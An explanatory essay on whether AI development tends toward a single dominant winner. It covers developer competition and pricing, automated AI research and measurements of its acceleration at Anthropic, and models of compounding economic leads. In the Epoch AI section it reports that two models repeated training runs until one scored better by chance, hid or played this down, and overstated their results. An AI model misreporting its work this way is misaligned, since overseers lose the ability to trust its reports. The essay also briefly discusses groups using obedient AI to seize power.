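Human labour has been the most widely useful input in history, yet no worker has monopolised it, because billions of people sell it and each can do only one person's work. Electricity also has a vast range of uses. Many power stations can supply the same grid, but a town usually has only one set of wires, since a second set would double the cost without adding much. Customers want the same electricity in both cases, so the difference between power stations and wires comes from the cost of supply.

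Strong demand can even make a market less lopsided. Suppose a task costs the leader $6 to do with its AI and costs its only rival $10. Customers want at most a million tasks a day, and the leader has enough chips to do two million. The leader can charge just under $10, sell to everyone and earn almost $4 million a day, while the rival earns nothing.

Now suppose customers want far more than both developers can supply, so the price settles at $30, and each developer has enough chips for two million tasks a day. The leader earns $48 million a day and the rival earns $40 million. The gap between them has doubled from $4 million to $8 million, so each still has a reason to want first place. But the rival, which earned nothing before, now earns nearly as much as the leader.

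One actor can take most of an unlimited market only if something stops its rivals from supplying the rest. Increasing returns might do this, if an actor with more compute could produce so much more cheaply that nobody else could cover their costs. A lead might also compound, with the leader's capacity growing faster than everyone else's. Or the leader could exclude its rivals by force, by law, or by controlling something they need.

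Increasing returns are a familiar source of monopoly, because a company that must spend a lot before its first sale needs many customers to recover the money. AI developers are in this position because they have to train a model before they can sell its work. If customers together pay $60 billion a year more than the models cost to run, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up, at most six developers can break even. If the cost of keeping up rises to $30 billion and the market stays the same size, only two can.

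Korinek and Vipra write that training costs are rising quickly, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but that better models also make the market bigger. They think it is unclear which will grow faster. If they are right, unsaturated demand helps keep several developers in business, and monopoly becomes more likely if demand levels off while training costs keep rising.

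Korinek and Vipra give several early examples of companies using control over money or technology to gain an advantage by excluding others. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that its new investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, not invest in rival developers. OpenAI also gave a few companies, including the bank Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before their competitors. A developer with much better automated workers than anyone else could go further, refusing to sell their labour and instead using it to compete with its former customers. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing a rule from electricity regulation that would require a developer to serve similar customers on equal terms.

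### How one supplier can win a limited market

Markets with limited demand can also have one dominant winner. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few stars earn much more than performers who are almost as good. Several average performances don't substitute for a great one in customers' eyes, and technology such as recording lets the best performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. Demand for music has a ceiling because people have limited hours to listen, but a few musicians can still collect most of the money.

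Network effects can have the same result. A messaging service becomes more useful to each person as their friends join it, so people gather on one service even though nobody needs to send an unlimited number of messages. Korinek and Vipra consider this effect much weaker for AI models. Someone who uses ChatGPT gets little direct benefit when a neighbour signs up. Conversations with users give a developer some extra training data, but that data isn't the main reason models improve.

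Rosen's account partly fits automated labour. A developer can copy its best AI worker as a studio copies a recording, but every working copy needs chips, so serving another million customers is far from free. How much customers would pay for the best also depends on the task. A company fighting a billion-dollar lawsuit may want the best lawyer available, human or AI, even if the next best is only slightly worse. To sort invoices, the same company will probably use the cheapest AI that makes few mistakes.

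The same reasoning applies to planning against an opponent, where having a slightly better planner may decide the outcome of a battle. The prize in this kind of competition can be large even if demand does not grow.

### How today's AI market divides

At the end of 2023, the AI market looked as if it might have a single winner. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI's models, sold by the company and by Microsoft, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. Google had 7 per cent, and Anthropic was too small to be listed separately.

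OpenAI's technical lead soon shrank. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking where users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The top models were close substitutes, and OpenAI's best would have won only about 55 per cent of comparisons with Google's. xAI had joined the top three within seventeen months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

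Prices fell as the models became more alike. OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than twenty months. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which suppliers of the same product undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of making one more unit. Developers then can't earn back the cost of training, and customers get nearly all the gains. A developer with a better or cheaper model can still make a profit, but on each sale that profit is limited to roughly what customers think the difference is worth.

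Suppliers of scarce inputs could profit more from such a market than the developers. One bank estimated in early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which nearly all the leading developers were buying.

By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI no longer had the highest revenue. Its revenue that quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50 per cent on the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of the year was thirteen times what it was a year earlier.

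The gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) that Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some similar deals. The figures also leave out Google and every other competitor, so they don't show market share. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an early lead in sales secures the market. OpenAI had the best-known product and most of the customers in 2023, and within three years a much smaller rival had caught up.

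Prices have continued to fall. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of complex programming tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI had released Astra less than four weeks earlier. The test results are OpenAI's own, reported by the Chinese technology writer 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. If OpenAI passed on the whole saving, customers would have to buy about five times as many tasks to keep its revenue from falling.

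OpenAI's revenue grew during a period of aggressive price cuts, which is consistent with an elasticity of demand above 1. But the models also improved during the quarter, and some of the growth may have come at competitors' expense, so the figures don't give a reliable estimate of elasticity. Comparing types of customer is more informative. 孙 reports that OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter while its consumer revenue grew by 20 per cent, and that each now makes up about half of the total. This would fit with demand for labour saturating later than demand for consumer products, since businesses have a great deal of work to hand over and people have limited time to chat. However, OpenAI was also making a special effort to win business customers.

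Neither company was making money. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion and had committed to spending $895 billion on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that was due within twelve months, roughly as much as the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

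Losses on this scale don't show that the market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra note that many online platforms competed fiercely and lost money heavily for years before one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits. Investors funded the losses because they hoped to own a survivor. AI companies may be following the same plan, although it is less certain to work because their network effects are weaker.

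*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) examines how strong demand would have to be to justify what developers spend on training large language models. In its model, each customer buys only when an AI is good enough for that customer's work, so the value of a better model depends on how many customers are still waiting for one. If each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price customers will pay, current spending is higher than a profit-seeking company would choose. To justify that spending, the price has to rise almost in proportion to quality.

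Developers might believe that demand for better AI is strong enough to justify their spending. But the model has only one developer, so it leaves out spending meant to keep ahead of a rival. Real developers may be spending more than sales alone would justify because they fear coming second or expect to gain more from using advanced AI than from selling it.

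## Would automated researchers make the leader's research accelerate?

A developer that can't sell all its automated labour at a good price could use it to build better AI instead. If the better AI did the next round of research faster, a head start might grow without any new chips. This works only if the automated researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### The software feedback loop

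The loop starts when a developer puts copies of its current model to work on AI research. The copies propose changes to how the next model learns, write the code and run experiments. Some of these changes increase software efficiency, which is the amount of useful work that a fixed set of chips can do. For instance, a change might halve the computation it takes to train or run a model of a given quality.

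When software efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many copies of its automated researchers, or have each copy do twice as much. Either way, its research capacity doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then comes sooner than the last if it takes less than twice as much work, and later if it takes more.

The full effect requires AI to do all the research. If people still have to do some of the steps, those steps limit the speed, however good the AI gets at the rest. AI could also design better chips and help build more of them, but factories take years to build, whereas a developer can use a new training method in its next model.

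### When progress speeds up

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done on the problem so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, to four times its earlier level. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double once.

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the total effort required by 2^(1/r). If compute is fixed and AI does all the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as productive, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The table applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

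| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 0.5 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 57 months | 295 months |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1, because efficiency would become infinite in a finite time.

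The starting speed matters too. If a huge automated workforce achieved the first doubling in one month instead of twelve, all ten doublings would take about six months with r at 1.2 and about two years with r at 0.8. So a developer could make enormous progress in a short time even if its research was slowing down.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One way to estimate r is to compare the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If effort doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

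Within that range, progress could either slow down or accelerate. With r at 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and with r at 3.6 it would take only about 60 per cent as long. Past data can't narrow the range much, partly because developers hired more people and bought more chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Harder ideas and duplicated work

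The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With r at 1.2, total effort has to grow by 78 per cent for each doubling of efficiency, but progress still accelerates because the doubling makes the automated researchers 100 per cent more productive. r will probably fall as software approaches the limit of what a chip can do, so the acceleration would be temporary. But even five doublings would make software 32 times more efficient.

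The economist Philip Trammell has raised the problem that many researchers working at once duplicate each other's effort. If the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers would make research only ten times faster.

Human researchers duplicate work too, which has slowed past progress, so estimates of r based on that progress already include the effect. If duplication stays as common, progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, but less than it would without duplication. With r at 1.2 and the square-root rule, each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the last, compared with 89 per cent with no duplication.

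AI copies might repeat each other's work less often than people do, because they can share every result at once, or more often, because identical copies tend to have the same ideas. Some of the gains would come from faster or better researchers rather than more of them, and one researcher who thinks ten times faster doesn't duplicate work the way ten researchers working in parallel can.

### Experiments need compute

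AI researchers have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips that other AI work uses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Some saw the limit as an engineering problem that developers could solve by building more compute, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

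Holding the compute for experiments fixed can greatly reduce the gain from extra labour. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, doubling the labour then makes research only 1.46 times faster. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If an estimate of 1.2 did not already allow for fixed compute, it would be too low for progress to accelerate, and each doubling would take about 22 per cent longer than the last.

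However, better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. If the compute needed for every experiment fell in step with software efficiency, labour and experiments would double together and the threshold would return to 1. The truth is probably in between, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so developers have to run some tests at close to full size.

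Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment. Eth and Davidson considered both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model, and found possible ways around each, but these are untested at the scale that matters. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research, but only once, and it would lose revenue.

### Is Anthropic's research already accelerating?

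METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a real developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

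METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

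METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. But it found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

The assessment doesn't measure r, because people were still doing part of the research and Anthropic was still adding compute. It is also hard to tell from one year of data whether research sped up once or has begun to accelerate continuously. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models fit that explanation less well, and including recent ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

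In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to hold back information that could speed up other developers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers must have become far more than twice as fast. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods. If each used to account for half of the growth in capability, and compute's contribution stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast as before for total growth to double.

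Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 for this step. She raises her final estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12.

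That agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR (2026), in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people struggle to estimate such effects accurately. Kwa estimated a gain in output per researcher of only about 2.5 times for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had better models by October, which could explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from assumptions about how labour, code and compute combine, which nobody has measured well.

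### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version that METR read. Using figures from that version, METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

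On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The announcement adds little to the evidence of acceleration from METR's measurements, but it shows that a leading developer expects its research to accelerate.

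### How much of the work does AI lead?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

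The ratings run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in this way, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none fully autonomously.

The rise is so steep that errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain all of it. But the 26 per cent doesn't mean that research became 26 per cent faster or that AI supplied a quarter of the good ideas, because a task can be common without mattering much. Claude also rated its own kind of work, and any tendency to exaggerate would affect the whole index.

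Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, which suggests that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first.

### Writing code and choosing what to investigate

The last tasks may well be harder. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's workshop, distinguishes engineering from science. Engineers write the code for an experiment, fix bugs and keep the experiment running. Scientists decide which question to investigate, design the experiment and work out what a surprising result means. In mid-2025 AI helped mostly with engineering.

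Engineering is easier to automate than choosing research questions because a developer can often check the result automatically, such as whether a program runs or a training method is faster. Nobody can check so quickly whether a research question was worth asking. In 15 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers similarly distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad ones.

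In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the whole process by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

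GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown, and most of the improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and they hid or played this down in their write-ups. A developer could try to make up for a low success rate by running thousands of copies and keeping the best result. But if the copies exaggerate, somebody has to check their work, which uses up some of the time the developer hoped to save.

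The models also had trouble carrying out ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, yet neither matched its result. Astra came closest, using a partial version of the published technique. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but gave up after several failed experiments.

This test is demanding because the human technique was a success that other researchers had already noticed, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail. The test covers only one technique, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across the field. But it counts against the claim that these models could already run the feedback loop alone.

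The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended research. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The paper's authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering for two such papers without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

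Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the agents could not have memorised the answers, and the judges knew the subject well. The result also fits METR's findings. AI can make Anthropic's researchers much faster by taking over the engineering while people still choose the direction.

### Why researchers disagree

The experts at CSET's workshop often misunderstood each other because they imagined automation unfolding in different ways. Toner and colleagues describe an explosion, in which AI does a growing share of the research and each improvement speeds up the next. They also describe a fizzle, in which AI's share grows too, but the research yields too little for the gains to compound. The explosion resembles an r above 1, and the fizzle resembles an r below 1.

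In the other scenarios, people stay involved. AI may never manage some steps, such as devising whole new research programmes, and those steps would then limit how fast research can go. Or the list of tasks may keep growing, so that whenever AI takes over one kind of work, further progress needs a new kind that only people can do. Research could still move very fast in that case.

New evidence doesn't easily change anyone's mind, because each side can explain it away. People who expect an explosion can blame a failure on the software tools around the model and expect developers to fix them soon, while those who expect a plateau can reply to each success that AI has automated only the tasks that are easy to specify and check. Both sides could interpret Claude's 26 per cent in their own way.

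In Field and colleagues' interviews with 25 researchers, those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only 2 of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Researchers at AI companies have seen unreleased models and watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which benefit when investors share that belief. Academics have their own reasons for caution, since some feared that colleagues would think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion.

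Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews and the workshop took place in summer 2025, before Anthropic's reported acceleration began, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking AI's progress through increasingly advanced research skills, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and finally setting the direction of a whole programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two. They also warn that signs of progress on the most advanced skills may not appear until shortly before full automation, so a rival that waited for clear evidence might have very little time to respond.

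## Does a lead grow until rivals cannot catch up, or is it copied away?

A rival that responds late loses little if it can soon copy what the leader has done, but it could lose almost everything if the leader turns faster research into more income, more chips and better AI, and so gets further ahead every year. In the past, new technologies usually reached rivals through trade, imitation, leaks or theft, a process economists call diffusion. How much the leader gains by coming first depends on whether diffusion could keep up with automated research.

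### How a larger economy could pull away

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that one country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. National economies have recently doubled about every thirty years, whatever their size. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that is eight times larger today will still be eight times larger in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

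He illustrates the idea with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. The economy's growth rate is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table uses k = 0.1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
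| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 86% |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 | 92% |

The larger economy would become infinite at time 5, so the equation can describe growth only until physical limits slow it down.

The smaller economy reaches a size of 2 at time 5, so it is always five units of time behind on the same path. A constant delay can thus become a huge gap in output. Davidson describes two economies that grow at 3 per cent a year, one of them 50 per cent larger and therefore about 14 years ahead. If the larger economy is still 14 years ahead when economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times larger.

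### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises several objections to his own argument, starting with trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same technology, the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

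He thinks the United States could reach that point by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its share would rise from 25 per cent to about 70 per cent, and the same increase would give China about two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution. An alliance would need a smaller gain, since on Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

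However, no country makes everything it needs. Chipmakers everywhere rely on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build those machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, its output would recover in about nineteen months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

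This reasoning assumes that all countries lose about equally. A country that lost its only source of chipmaking machines might suffer much more than the country that makes them, and its growth would depend on chips more than ever.

### Would rivals copy the leader's discoveries?

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leaders had to make, which is partly how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. AI developers copy each other too. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computation spent on each answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1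 model.

Trade would spread the new technology even without spies. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn the most by selling their AI's labour abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would build more robots there. Each sale would make the American company richer but also help Germany catch up.

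To outgrow the world, a country's government would have to forbid many of these profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably succeed if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss and made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks it more likely that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI to run the country, or that America and its allies would act together to outgrow authoritarian states.

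Members of such an alliance might worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and the government could prevent a split within a single country.

Even a country that outgrew the rest would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leading country could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the Sun's output would have far more energy than all the others combined.

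A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its machines would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. He originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matched people at all work. He later thought much faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already improved its own software as far as it could. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

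### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2019 essay argued that even gradual progress could produce a decisive lead, thinks Davidson expects too much copying. Human engineers need time to take a new product apart, learn how it works and figure out how to manufacture it. If that takes them a year and the leader's AI makes progress at a hundred times the normal pace, the leader gains a century's worth of normal progress in that time. Leaks should also become rarer, because few people would know the secrets and spies would have no human researchers to recruit.

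Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but he thinks rivals learn more from published results and products on sale. He also expects rivals to have capable AI of their own. Imitators start with more clues than inventors, so he sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation.

Kokotajlo replies that the rival's AI would be worse. If it made copying ten times faster, the year of work would take five weeks. In that time the leader, still working at a hundred times the normal pace, would make about ten years' worth of progress, and the copied product would be obsolete. On this view, a six-month lead at the start of such a period is like a fifty-year lead today.

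They also disagree about what happens when improvements in software run out. Davidson thinks rivals would soon have equally good AI, so to stay ahead the leader would have to control most of the world's useful machinery by then. Suppliers such as ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait a few months and work with the second developer. Kokotajlo expects industry to grow explosively while the AI is still improving, and he thinks the leader could find a way round a stubborn supplier or sabotage its rivals. Nobody has observed research or industry at close to these speeds, so the disagreement rests mostly on guesses about how long copying would take and how fast factories could multiply.

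### A model with both outcomes

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND in which a lead can be either temporary or compounding. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage only if it reinforces itself, however large or small it is now. Such an advantage doesn't imply military dominance, since a much poorer country can still deter its rival.

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or an alliance, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap compares how good their AI is, the deployment gap compares how much their economies use it, and the hardware gap compares how many chips, data centres and power supplies they have to run it. Sytsma expresses each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

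The leader starts with a temporary advantage that lasts between three months and two years. After that, how fast the technology gap (x) and the deployment gap (z) change depends only on their current sizes. If hardware is plentiful, x changes at a rate of ax + mz a year and z at a rate of nx + bz a year.

- a is the technology gap's effect on itself. It is negative if rivals copy faster than the leader can build on its advantage, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than rivals can copy.
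- b is the same for deployment. Sytsma assumes it is always negative, because rivals imitate successful uses and the leader's own market fills up.
- m measures how much a developer learns from wide use of its AI.
- n measures how much better AI increases use.

A lead dies away only if each gap tends to close on its own, at least on average, and this tendency is stronger than the boost the gaps give each other. In symbols, a + b must be below zero and a × b must be greater than m × n. Suppose the two gaps are equal and a and b are both −0.2, so each gap shrinks by 20 per cent a year on its own. If m and n are 0.1, each gap also gains 10 per cent a year from the other, so both shrink by 10 per cent a year. If m and n are 0.3, both grow by 10 per cent a year, even though rivals are copying as fast as before.

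### Three routes to a compounding lead

The most direct route to a growing gap is self-reinforcing technology, which resembles the software feedback loop. In the model, b is always negative, so any positive a, however small, makes a × b negative. The second condition then fails, and the gap grows.

A lead can also grow through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which widespread use improves the leader's AI and the improvement attracts more users. In the example with m and n at 0.3, the flywheel makes the lead grow without any self-reinforcing technology.

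The remaining route is reinvestment in hardware. When chips are scarce, a leader can deploy more AI only by adding hardware, but its higher income lets it buy more than the follower can afford. Let g be the effect of the income gap on the hardware gap, and e be the hardware gap's tendency to close on its own. If capital moves quickly and a is negative, the lead compounds when m × g is greater than a × (e + g), so a chip shortage can protect the leader.

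This route requires heavy investment. With a and e at −0.2 and very strong learning from use (m at 0.9), g has to exceed about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means spending nearly 4 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. With m at 0.3, it takes about 8 per cent. Worldwide spending on cloud computing was about 0.4 per cent of GDP in late 2025. The top of Sytsma's range, 10 per cent, represents something like a wartime mobilisation.

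Sytsma ran the model for both fast and slow capital movement. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't stop the lead from compounding if technology and deployment already reinforce each other.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from wide ranges. Each run simulated twenty years, and he counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. If the two started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to get that far ahead. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest initial advantages.

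| Initial advantage | Capital | Lead dies away | Lead grows, but stays below a hundredfold | Lead reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of runs, whether the initial advantage lasted three months or two years. A longer advantage mainly meant that the leads that did compound were larger after twenty years.

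In the study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, technology was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 runs reached that gap without self-reinforcing technology, 80 through hardware reinvestment and 2 through the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely works alone because hardware shortages soon limit growth in use. A summary with the same title gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

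### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew *a*, the technology gap's effect on itself, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Every positive value makes the lead compound, and five eighths of that range is positive, so the choice of range alone guaranteed a growing gap in about 62 per cent of the runs. The 80 per cent figure therefore should not be read as the probability that a lead will compound.

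The technology gap reinforced itself in roughly 2,500 runs, and 1,942 of these (78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. In the other 1,500 or so, the technology gap tended to close on its own, and only 82 (about 5 per cent) got that far. Someone who puts the chance of self-reinforcing technology at 20 per cent, rather than the 62 per cent in these runs, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 per cent of cases. The chance of dominance therefore depends largely on the sign of a, which the simulations can't determine.

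Sytsma has some evidence for the lower end of his range, because studies of past research suggest that its commercial value fades by about 15 per cent a year. The upper end, about 0.5, has no precedent. To get it, he starts from an estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months. He then assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the leader's extra speed.

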